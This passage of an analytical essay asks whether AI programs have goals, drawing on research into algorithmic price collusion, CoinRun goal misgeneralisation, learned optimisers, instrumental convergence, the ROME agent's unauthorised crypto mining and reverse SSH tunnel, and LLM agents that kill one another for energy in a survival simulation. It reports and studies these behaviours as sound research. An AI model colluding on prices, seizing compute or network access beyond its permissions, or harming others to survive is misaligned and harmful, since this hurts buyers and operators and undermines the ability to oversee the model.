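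In the pairs that had settled at $1.78, the rival responded in the round after the forced cut by lowering its price about 13 percent, to roughly $1.54, whether the cut had been large or small. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds of the cut. The program forced to cut its price lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profits on average. Across all pairs, the rival's response made the cut unprofitable more than 95 percent of the time.

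After a small forced price cut, both programs went even lower in the next round before raising their prices again. This makes sense as a punishment and is hard to explain as prices simply drifting back to their earlier level. The program that had been forced to cheat also priced low in that round, although its rival's last price had still been high, because its table already reflected what usually happened after a cut.

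Two comparisons support this reading. Programs with no memory of past prices can't punish rivals, and their gains were modest. Punishment should also deter programs less when they give little weight to future profits, and at a discount factor of 0.35, the gain fell to 16 percent. Up to 12 of those 16 points could come from the coarse list of prices, which didn't include the exact competitive price.

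So an observer who supposes that a program wants to keep prices high, and will punish a rival for undercutting, makes good predictions about that pair. The predictions are worse for a new pair. When Calvano and colleagues matched programs with partners they had not trained with, the profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent, because each program had learned to coordinate with one particular partner. With more training, the profit gain recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

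### High prices from poor learning

A pair of programs can also end up with high prices because they have learned badly. Suppose two programs always happen to try new prices at the same moment. When both charge $1.92 they earn about $34 each, and when both charge $1.47 they earn about $22. Neither ever charges $1.66 while the other stays at $1.92, so neither learns that this would earn it $41. Both learn to keep their prices high. If a researcher forced one of them to undercut, the other would keep charging $1.92 and the one that undercut would earn more. Customers would see the same prices as before, but without any threat of retaliation keeping them high.

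Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied programs that ran batteries, buying electricity, storing it and selling it later. The programs had only past market prices and their own earnings to learn from, and they quickly reached decisions that seemed collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that these decisions only looked like collusion and resulted from imperfect exploration rather than excessive sophistication. They also found that a regulator might improve outcomes by intervening while the programs were learning.

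In a later paper, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues answered a similar challenge from John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes. They said that the programs Asker and colleagues studied explored mechanically, whereas their own explored at random, and that programs that explore at random do learn genuine collusion. This seems right about their own experiment, because the forced price cut gave direct evidence of punishment, but high prices in another market may have a different cause. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that simulated traders that learn by reinforcement earned collusive profits without agreement, communication or intent. Two separate mechanisms produced these profits under different conditions.

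Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) accept in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning can learn to collude, but object that it takes too long to matter to a firm. If a round lasts five minutes, 850,000 rounds take about eight years. They add that the experiments commit both firms to the same program, with the same settings and list of prices, starting at the same moment. A firm would have reason to back out, since the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried did better. They think this much synchronisation suggests that the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement, in which case the collusion would begin with people.

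Calvano and colleagues had already acknowledged the problem of speed, but replied that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle and that firms could do much of the training in simulations. The point about simulations is only partly convincing, given how much the programs had to relearn with new partners. Their results show that programs can learn to punish undercutting, but not that this often happens in shops.

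A regulator who wants lower prices needs to know which explanation is correct. If the programs have explored too little, more exploration should show that undercutting is profitable, and prices should fall. If they have learned to punish, a firm that undercuts will start a price war and may conclude that it was right to keep its price high. Slowing the programs' reactions to one another would then be a more promising remedy, because a firm that undercut its rival could keep the extra sales for longer.

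### Language models as shopkeepers

A language model doesn't need 850,000 rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both firms in much the same market for 300 rounds. Each round, the model received the production cost, up to 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and any plans and insights it had written in the previous round. It then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and set a price. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority. They didn't mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was also a program.

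The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. One included a reminder not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other included a statement that a firm which prices below its competitor will usually sell more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the reminder led to much higher ones. Profits in those runs came close to what a monopolist would earn, and prices sometimes exceeded what a monopolist would charge. The models given the reminder also had the information that lower prices usually sell more, since they consistently gave that answer when asked.

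In February 2026, the researchers repeated the profit-focused version with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit was $27.19, again assuming a unit cost of $1. This is a profit gain of about 43 percent by the measure that Calvano and colleagues used. The Q-learning programs achieved a much larger gain, but GPT-5.2 needed only 300 rounds.

Other experiments have since found related behaviour. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes simulated firms run by language models that divided a market by specialising in different goods, without communicating directly. It also describes work in which online platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping assistants.

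### Did the written reasons affect the prices?

The models' notes sometimes read like statements of a motive. One included advice to avoid sudden price cuts because they might start a price war. But such sentences might have no effect on the prices a model sets, so Fish and colleagues ran an experiment to find out.

The researchers chose three sentences about avoiding a price war from the models' notes. They then returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced the model's own notes with one of the sentences and let the model set its price again. Doing this with each sentence, for both models in all 42 runs and at 12 different rounds, gave 3,024 new prices. On average, these were about 4 cents higher than the original prices. When the researchers inserted sentences about undercutting the competitor instead, prices fell by about 4 cents. Deleting the old notes could also have affected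 prices, but it can't explain why they moved in opposite directions, so the content of the sentences must have mattered.

This is better evidence than the notes alone would be, although 4 cents is a small part of the 45-cent gap between the competitive price and the monopoly price. The phrase "price war" was also rare, appearing in only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. The inserted sentences raised prices less in the profit-focused runs, where prices were already higher. Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that models with those instructions already tended to avoid price wars, even when they didn't write about them.

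There is weaker evidence that the models punished one another. In the profit-focused runs, when one firm cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its price by about 1 cent in the next round. In the other runs, the response was about a fifth of that. The researchers inferred this from prices the models chose themselves, which is a less clear test than forcing one model to undercut the other. The punishment was also very mild compared with the 13 percent cuts made by the Q-learning programs.

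The researchers also told the models that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. A seller who cares less about the future should worry less about a price war and be more willing to undercut. But the average price hardly changed, from $1.689 to $1.685, and notes about price wars became 1.7 times as common. This could mean the models were not weighing present against future profits very carefully. However, the researchers didn't specify how much to discount the future, and a patient seller might reasonably have kept its price high anyway.

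### What the law asks

The main American law against cartels, section 1 of the Sherman Act, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a court looks for an agreement. Two petrol station owners who meet and fix a price break the law, but they generally don't if each watches the other's sign and independently decides not to undercut it, even if drivers pay just as much.

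There are sensible reasons for this. A seller can hardly avoid taking a rival's prices into account, and although a judge can order managers to stop meeting, she would struggle to say what the seller should do instead. Evidence of intent also helps a court distinguish a secret arrangement from two sensible reactions to the same market. Calvano and colleagues add that the law has been lenient partly because people find it very hard to collude without talking. That reason is weaker if programs find it easier.

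A court will usually find no cartel when no person has agreed to anything. Fish and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a cautious merchant asks a language model whether it will lead her to collude with other sellers. The model assures her that it won't, as ChatGPT did when the researchers asked it in October 2024. Her competitor does the same. Both use the model in good faith, and their customers pay more. The merchants did not intend to collude, and the law does not treat the model as capable of guilt.

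The law can still apply to people who use programs to collude. Den Boer and colleagues think competition authorities should for now concentrate on firms that use software to carry out a cartel agreement or write it intending to collude. Recent American measures mostly have a similar focus. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or from coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. In November 2025, the US Justice Department proposed a settlement that would restrict the use of competitors' confidential data by RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Neither measure clearly covers two separate programs that learn from prices anyone can see.

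In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin compare AI programs to agents who act for someone else and can do harm, but have no intentions of their own. They argue that the law should therefore judge such programs by objective standards, as it often judges people. For example, a driver who fails to take reasonable care is liable for an accident she never meant to cause. In practice, the people and companies that design and use the programs would have to meet these standards, since they are the ones who can reduce the risk and pay for the damage. A company could not escape liability by showing that its software had no state of mind.

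This works well for accidents, where we can usually tell what went wrong, but it is harder to apply to prices, because charging a lot is not in itself illegal. A court would need some other sign that a firm had been careless. Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated market. If the program punished undercutting, the firm might be liable, whatever its managers intended. But a program that had merely failed to learn would pass this test, although it might charge the same price. A rule that made firms liable for the high price itself would cover both programs, but courts would need a reliable estimate of the competitive price, and the rule would penalise merchants who had no practical way of knowing that their prices were too high.

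Prosecutors already expect firms to know something about their pricing software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He said a company can't claim to take competition law seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. This expectation gives firms a reason to test their programs, even where the law does not make them liable for what the programs learn.

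### Whose aim is it?

The firms gain from the high prices and the buyers lose. In the dollar version of the experiment, raising the price from $1.47 to $1.92 cuts sales from about 94 units a round to about 73. People who still buy pay 45 cents more per unit, and some of the others go without. Buyers lose the same amount whether the programs are punishing each other or have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable.

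The Q-learning program is a borderline case of having an aim. Like the chess program, it picks the option with the highest number. But the chess program works out what each move would lead to, while the pricing program only looks up how profitable each price has been in the past. If the firm started rewarding it for sales volume instead of profit, it would keep charging its old prices until new experience had overwritten enough of its table, much as the overtrained mice kept pressing the lever. Lowering the value of a rook, by contrast, changes the chess program's next move. The pricing program's success is therefore closer to trained habit than to planning, and by the definitions used here it is an accidentally successful optimiser. That remains true when it has learned to punish its rival, because the punishment, though real, doesn't require an aim of keeping the rival in line.

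The case for an aim is stronger with the language models. Their instructions explicitly state the goal of long-run profit, their notes connect that goal with avoiding a price war, and changing the notes changes the price. Avoiding a price war looks like an instrumental goal, at least in some rounds. A firm can have that goal without wishing to help its competitor, so it isn't the same as an aim to collude. It also doesn't always increase profit. When a model with the profit-focused instructions competed against one whose instructions mentioned undercutting, the profit-focused model charged more and earned less.

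The programs receive none of the money. High prices are probably no better for a Q-learning program than extra memory is for a parasite in Tierra. If a language model does want its user to make money, a profitable round may be slightly good for it on a desire-based theory of welfare.

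## A game agent that seemed to want the coin

In the pricing experiments, researchers learned what a program was doing by forcing it into a situation it would not have entered by itself. The simple video game CoinRun became a well-known example of why such tests matter. An agent that played it well throughout training seemed to want the coin, but no longer seemed to want it after researchers moved it.

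*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents handle levels they weren't trained on. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. The character must get past obstacles, some of them moving, and dies if it touches one. The player earns a reward only for collecting the coin. A computer generates the levels, so researchers can have as many as they need.

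### The coin moves

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to play the game. The network chose each move from the current screen image, with no memory of earlier images, and earned 10 points for each coin. It trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, and the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end of the level. By the end of training, it reliably reached the coin.

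The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. During training, getting the coin and going right had required the same moves, so an agent that learned to do either would have earned the same reward.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in new circumstances but appears to use them for a different goal. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. An incapable agent can cause accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal may do more damage because it pursues that goal effectively.

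*CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment with the same set-up, in which the agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50 percent, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent picked up coins that lay in its path and otherwise ran past them. Anyone who only counted coins might have missed this and concluded that the agent wanted the coin but was rather bad at finding it.

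A little variety in training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins scattered only across the rightmost fifth of each level could find coins anywhere.

The original agent might have learned to go right, or it might have learned to head for the tall wall where the coin had always been. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right.

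The network in this experiment had two outputs. The actor chose the moves, and the critic predicted how much reward would follow. Training used those predictions to improve the actor. The critic's predictions were highest when the character stood just to the left of the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. If the actor had been pursuing the positions with the highest predicted reward, it would have stopped at the wall.

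The critic's output looks much like the chess program's evaluation score. But the chess program uses its score to pick every move, while the trained actor picks moves without using the critic. A number inside a system may therefore look like a measure of what the system values without influencing what it does next.

### Habits and learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what the system itself optimises for. Its example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without trying to. A person searched through possible designs and found one that works, so all the optimising took place before the cap existed.

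Hubinger and colleagues use "optimiser" in a narrower sense than the one used here. For them, a system is an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The minimax chess program qualifies, and its programmers built the search deliberately. Hubinger and colleagues are interested in networks that learn to search during training without anyone designing them to. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word meaning "below", because it is one level below the training process. A plainer name is "learned optimiser".

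Evolution shows that this can happen. Natural selection produced human brains, which can plan, by favouring ancestors who left more descendants. But people have goals other than leaving descendants, and some who could have children decide not to.

Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when training might produce a search. Suppose a system will face N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different solution. Training can put in a total effort P. Producing a system that can do an amount x of searching for itself uses up f(x) of that effort, and the rest goes into tuning the system's responses in advance. The total effort that bears on any one situation is then

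(P − f(x)) / N + x

Tuning has to cover every situation, so the model divides it by N, the number of kinds of situation. But the system can apply its full search ability to whichever situation it is in. To take invented numbers, suppose the total tuning available, P, is 10,000, and producing a search worth 50 uses up 4,000 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, tuning alone gives 1,000 for each, while tuning and search together give 650. With 1,000 kinds, tuning alone gives 10 and the combination gives 56. Search is therefore more likely to help when situations vary a great deal. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it explains why rules are enough for noughts and crosses and not for chess.

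The agent may have had little need to learn to search during CoinRun training. The levels looked different, but a player could finish any of them by heading right and dodging whatever came next. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not show that the agent was a learned optimiser. Their results are compatible with either a set of trained responses or a search for routes to the right.

The agent's habit was at least flexible, since a fixed sequence of jumps would have failed in a new level. In another experiment, the team trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still found its way to the corner, through mazes it had never seen. Reaching a place in a maze often requires moving away from it first, so this looks a little more like planning, but a large enough collection of trained responses might produce the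 same behavior.

The difference would matter in a new situation. In a CoinRun level where the only way to the right-hand end starts with a ladder on the left, an agent that searches for routes should be able to find the ladder, while one that has only learned to run and jump to the right would keep running into an obstacle. A learned optimiser with the wrong objective would be more worrying because it could pursue that objective in ways that never came up in training.

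### A score for goal-directedness

An observer can judge how well a supposed goal predicts an agent's behaviour without knowing whether the agent searches. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) take this idea from Dennett and score how much better the goal predicts the agent's choices than random guessing would.

To test whether an agent is pursuing a particular goal, researchers can model agents that pursue it with every degree of skill. For each level of success, they use the most random behaviour that would achieve it, to avoid assuming anything more about the agent. They then choose the level that best fits what the real agent does. A clumsy agent can therefore still count as goal-directed.

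Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, and a share q of its choices match the supposed goal. The observer's model gives the matching option a probability of p. Her score per choice is

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p) − ln ½

The first two terms measure how well the model predicts the choices, and the last subtracts the value for random guessing. The score is highest when p equals q. If 9 choices in 10 match, the first two terms add up to 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. Random guessing gets −0.693, so the score is about 0.37 nats, where a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 yes-or-no answers. With 8 matches in 10, the score is 0.19. It rises from 0 when half the choices match to 0.69 when all do.

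We can apply this to a simplified CoinRun in which the agent can only go left or right, and goes right 9 times in 10. In training, the coin is always on the right, so "seeks the coin" and "goes right" both score 0.37. Now suppose the coin is equally often on either side. The agent still goes right 9 times in 10, so it goes towards the coin only half the time. The score for "seeks the coin" falls to 0, while the score for "goes right" stays at 0.37. In the real game, the coin starts somewhere to the character's right, so the score for seeking it would probably not fall to 0.

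The score also reflects how hard a goal is to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. They widened the goal area from one square to four and calculated the score of an agent that played perfectly each time. The score for wanting to reach the area fell as the area grew, because more ways of behaving would have reached it. Similarly, someone who arrives at a particular house gives better evidence of having meant to go there than someone who arrives in the right town.

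An agent that always ran away from the coin would score 0.69 for "seeks the coin", because the coin's position would still predict all its moves. MacDermott and colleagues say that anyone who dislikes this result could give such agents a negative score.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge two more serious limits of the score. It applies only to the conditions in which it was measured, as the simplified CoinRun shows. It also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Any agent that behaves consistently gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, but this is about as uninformative as saying that Dennett's lectern wants to stay where it is. An observer who considers too few outcomes can miss a real goal. The researchers suggest that examining how a network works might eventually help with both problems.

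### Inside a language-model agent

Arghal and colleagues tried to combine the two kinds of evidence in their study of a language model in mazes. If the agent used the rough map that their probes recovered, errors in that map might explain some of the agent's mistakes.

The researchers compared the agent's moves with the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5 percent matched. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9 percent would have been right if the decoded map had been correct. Some of the agent's errors may be like those of a person who wants to catch a train but goes to the wrong platform because she has misread the timetable.

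However, the real maze predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded map did, matching about 87 percent of them. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because their method forced the map to place the agent and the goal each in one exact square, although the model's own information about their positions was blurred. That is plausible, but it also means the decoded map is at best a poor copy of whatever the agent used.

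The researchers also looked for plans. A probe that read the model's activity just after it had finished reasoning identified the next move 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Longer plans were harder to recover. A probe that read the activity before the reasoning got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing.

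The team also ran a preliminary test of whether such internal states affect the agent's moves. They replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the agent's moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where they had used probes to read the map had no effect. The researchers therefore regard the causal link as unproven.

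The agent fetched a useless key in 17 percent of runs, but this figure understates its attraction to keys. In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in identical mazes without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that its instructions did not fully override this association.

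### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score from this kind of research describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system.

Much of Rajcic and Søgaard's case concerns what exactly the goal is. When a mouse runs towards some cheese, it may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or to keep other mice from having it. Each experiment can rule out some of these descriptions, but one can always add detail to the rest. They also point out that the measure is designed for one agent in a world that does not respond to it. If two mice watch each other, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes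 impractical.

They also doubt that looking inside a system would reliably reveal its goal. The same goal may take a different physical form in different systems, so a probe that recognises it in one network may miss it in another. To illustrate, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw numbers which task it had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance.

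The score does depend on which goals and conditions the observer chooses, but once she has chosen them, the result does not depend on her. Anyone who runs the moved-coin test will find that "goes right" predicts the CoinRun agent better than "seeks the coin". Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and it can still be measured. This reply is close to Dennett's answer to Nozick, that an observer may choose whether to take the intentional stance but not whether it will work.

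Some descriptions of a goal are better than others, even when it is hard to describe the goal completely. Langosco and colleagues had several candidates for what their agent was pursuing, and the permeable wall eliminated one of them. They could not rule out every alternative, but scientists rarely can. If the remaining descriptions don't lead to different predictions about a case that someone cares about, it may not be worth choosing between them.

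The failed classifier is weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows only that one method could not identify the task from the raw numbers of very simple networks that sorted points into groups. Arghal and colleagues recovered information about the goal's location from a network's activity while it was working on a task. But they had difficulty changing the agent's route, which supports Rajcic and Søgaard's warning against treating whatever a probe finds as the goal itself.

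The two sides disagree less than the title suggests. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They would prefer to put agents in realistic simulations and watch how the agents behave as conditions change. That would be a sensible way to test a supposed motive, whether or not the result counts as a measurement.

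### Why an agent might want resources

Some writers think we can predict part of what an advanced AI system will want without knowing its final goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a machine built only to play chess would try to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, unless its designers took precautions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, arguing that certain things, including resources, would help an intelligent agent achieve almost any goal, so we should expect agents with very different goals to seek them. People call this the instrumental convergence thesis.

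The thesis is about planners, and Omohundro had in mind a machine that could reason about itself and the world. A minimax chess program might win more games with a faster processor, but it won't try to get one, because its search contains only chess positions. A resource becomes an instrumental goal for a system only if the system can represent the resource, work out that it would help, and find a worthwhile way to get it.

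The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has questioned whether the conclusion follows even for perfectly rational planners. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagines choosing an agent's desires at random and asks what it would be rational for the agent to do. He finds that such an agent would be somewhat more likely to keep its options open, leave less to chance and preserve its present desires. But he finds no similar tendency to acquire resources, and he thinks the tendencies he does find only weakly support Bostrom's fears.

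A small example shows how both could be partly right. An agent is in a building with ten rooms, one of them locked, and its goal is to reach a room picked at random. The key to the locked room is out of the way, so the agent has a reason to fetch it for only one of the ten possible goals. If the agent must choose between a corridor that leads to eight of the rooms and one that leads to the other two, it should choose the first for eight of the ten goals. A random goal therefore makes the agent likely to prefer the corridor with more rooms, but unlikely to have a reason to fetch the key.

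Defenders of Bostrom can answer that money and computing power are useful for many more goals than the key to one room is. They can add that nobody picks an AI system's goals at random, since companies train agents to do difficult work and more computing power often helps with that. These are good points, but they make the prediction depend on the particular agent and its task. For example, an agent that has to correct the spelling in a single document has little use for a second server.

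Observers can also mistake a trained habit for an instrumental goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. Each chest it opened earned a reward and used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. They then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it had.

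The agent seems to have become attracted to keys because they were useful in training. If it had wanted them only to open chests, it would have stopped collecting them once it had enough. A result by MacDermott and colleagues helps explain why such cases are hard to spot. If an agent can affect a final goal only through an intermediate one, it will score at least as highly for pursuing the intermediate goal as for pursuing the final one. It can therefore be impossible to tell whether the agent is pursuing something as a means or as an end until someone changes the circumstances.

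### ROME and the cryptocurrency

In March 2026, news outlets reported that an AI agent had started mining cryptocurrency without anyone asking it to. Mining means running calculations that earn units of a digital currency. The agent, ROME, is a language model that a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained to write code, run commands and carry out long tasks. The reports were based on *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper in which the developers describe how they built ROME.

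The paper confirms that early one morning, a firewall at Alibaba Cloud reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers at first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. When the team compared the times of the alerts with its training records, it found that the unusual traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team also found in the logs that the agent had initiated the steps that led to the traffic.

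The developers say that the agent diverted graphics processors from training to mining. In what they call the most striking case, it also opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside computer. Such a tunnel lets someone outside a network send commands into it, and a firewall that blocks only incoming connections will not stop it because the connection starts from inside. The agent had not been asked to mine or open tunnels, and did not need to do either to complete its tasks.

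Journalists quickly attributed a motive to ROME. According to IBTimes Singapore's *Alibaba Built an AI to Write Code*, the agent "apparently reasoned" that more computing resources and money would help it do its job better. ETV Bharat's *Alibaba's AI Model Autonomously Mined Cryptocurrency And Created Network Tunnels During Training* (2026) presented the episode as an example of resource-seeking that safety researchers had predicted. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* instead suggested that reinforcement learning had encouraged the agent to explore actions that might bring rewards.

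The developers do not report any such reasoning by the agent in their account of the incident. They call the events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. This phrase seems to leave open whether the mining was for anything, since something instrumental is a means to an end but a side effect need not be. They also do not say how long the mining lasted, how much computing power it used, what happened to any money it earned, or who controlled the computer at the other end of the tunnel.

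Wanting more computing power would not easily explain ROME's mining, because mining uses computing power to make money. It would have left the agent with less for its task unless the agent could spend the proceeds on more. The agent may have planned to do that, but the developers do not describe any attempt to buy anything. It may also have wanted money itself, but that would need a separate explanation.

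The mining could have been a trained habit, with no plan behind it. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a useless action if it often occurs in the same episodes as useful ones, much as the maze agent learned to collect more keys than it could use. The model may also have seen mining scripts in its training text and reproduced one when a server resembled those where people run them. But this explanation is as speculative as the newspapers'. Nobody has shown that episodes with mining earned higher rewards, or that mining became more common as training went on.

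Chance may also have played a part. The developers trained ROME on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks. If an agent does something strange once in 100,000 attempts, it will do so about ten times in a million, at irregular intervals. Ten incidents might alarm anyone who saw only the firewall alerts. To calculate a score for "wants to mine", we would also need to know how often the agent could have mined but didn't.

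The developers could learn more by restarting the agent from just before the mining began and running the same episode many times, changing one thing at a time. If the agent mined to get computing power for its task, it should mine less when it already has plenty, and should try to exchange the currency for computing power when it doesn't. If it wanted money for its own sake, extra computing power might lead it to mine more. If it was repeating a habit, it might keep mining after the developers had made the currency worthless, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it would no longer eat.

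The team responded by building training tasks with hidden temptations to act unsafely, and examples of how to complete them safely. This could work whether the mining came from a plan or a habit, since training can change both, although a planner might find another way to achieve the same goal. Blocking unauthorised outgoing connections should also help in either case.

Nobody loses anything when the CoinRun agent runs past a coin, but ROME's mining used computing power its developers had set aside for training and raised their costs. The evidence so far does not show whether ROME succeeded deliberately or by accident, and it gives little reason to think the mining benefited ROME. Even on a desire-based theory of welfare, ROME would have benefited only if it wanted the money or something the money could bring.

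## Language models in a simulated world with scarce energy

Nobody expected ROME to mine cryptocurrency, so the comparisons that might have explained it had not been set up. A planned experiment can include them. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami describe a simulated world in which language models need energy to stay alive and can kill one another to get it. The researchers did not instruct the models to survive, but some killed anyway, and the researchers concluded that certain models have genuine survival instincts.

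### Energy, offspring and attack

The researchers took their design from Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which agents with simple fixed rules compete for resources on a grid, but used a language model to control each agent. The grid has 30 rows and 30 columns, and an agent sees the five-by-five block of squares around it. Moving one square uses 2 units of energy and staying put uses 1. An agent that steps onto an energy source gains 50 units and uses up the source, though new sources appear over time. Producing an offspring uses 150 units. Agents can also send messages, give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. An agent that runs out of energy dies, and the program removes it.

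At every step, the model receives a list of what is nearby, the agent's energy level and its notes from the last three steps. It writes its reasoning and then an action, which the program carries out. Masumori and Ikegami used eight models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of each; Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku; and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

An agent alone on the grid looked for energy without being told to. It gathered two to three times as much when the model received the agent's surroundings as coordinates as when it received a map drawn in text characters. So an agent that starves may still be motivated to find energy but be bad at reading the map.

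Masumori and Ikegami studied reproduction separately, with attacks and sharing switched off and energy plentiful. To save money, they used only GPT-4o-mini. The population grew exponentially for 200 steps, and few agents died. They think this suggests an intrinsic drive to reproduce. But reproduction was one of only six options listed for the agents, and they report no comparison with agents that chose at random. Most agents also reproduced when they had barely more than the 150 units of energy that reproduction used, which left them with almost none. This was fairly safe when energy was plentiful, but it is odd behavior for an agent that puts survival first.

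In a longer run of 1,000 steps, the researchers allowed every action and limited the population to 60. GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents tended to share less when they attacked more, and GPT-4.1-mini agents kept trying to reproduce and hardly shared.

The killings that attracted the most attention came from a much smaller experiment. The researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no more anywhere on the grid. An agent that stayed put could last about 20 steps. Killing its neighbour at once would give it about 20 more steps, which might help if energy appeared. They also repeated the experiment with one sentence added to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game."

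| Model | Attacked (standard prompt) | Shared (standard prompt) | Attacked ("game" prompt) | Shared ("game" prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
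| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami's summary reports attack rates of over 80 percent "in the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that level in their results. They also say that larger models are more aggressive, though GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this experiment.

The paper doesn't give the number of trials. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported spread in the number of gifts fits six trials exactly, so there were probably six for each model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials out of six, and all eight models together attacked in 11 out of 48. The drop in GPT-4o's attacks from five trials to one under the game prompt might be luck. If the extra sentence made no difference and the six trials with attacks fell at random among the twelve, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 percent of the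 time.

### What the prompt said about death

Masumori and Ikegami are right that they never told the agents to survive, but they did tell them a good deal about dying. In the standing instructions, they warn that agents whose energy drops below zero "die and are removed from the world", and explain that agents can "attack and kill" others to get their energy. At each step, the model also receives the agent's age, counted in "steps survived", and the names of its parent, its descendants and any agent that has attacked it. The model must then write what it wants to do next and describe its thoughts and feelings.

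A model that reads all this has no information about what would count as doing well, but it has read a lot about life, death, family and enemies, so we should expect it to write about survival. One agent messaged its neighbour, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Another attacked and added, "No hard feelings."

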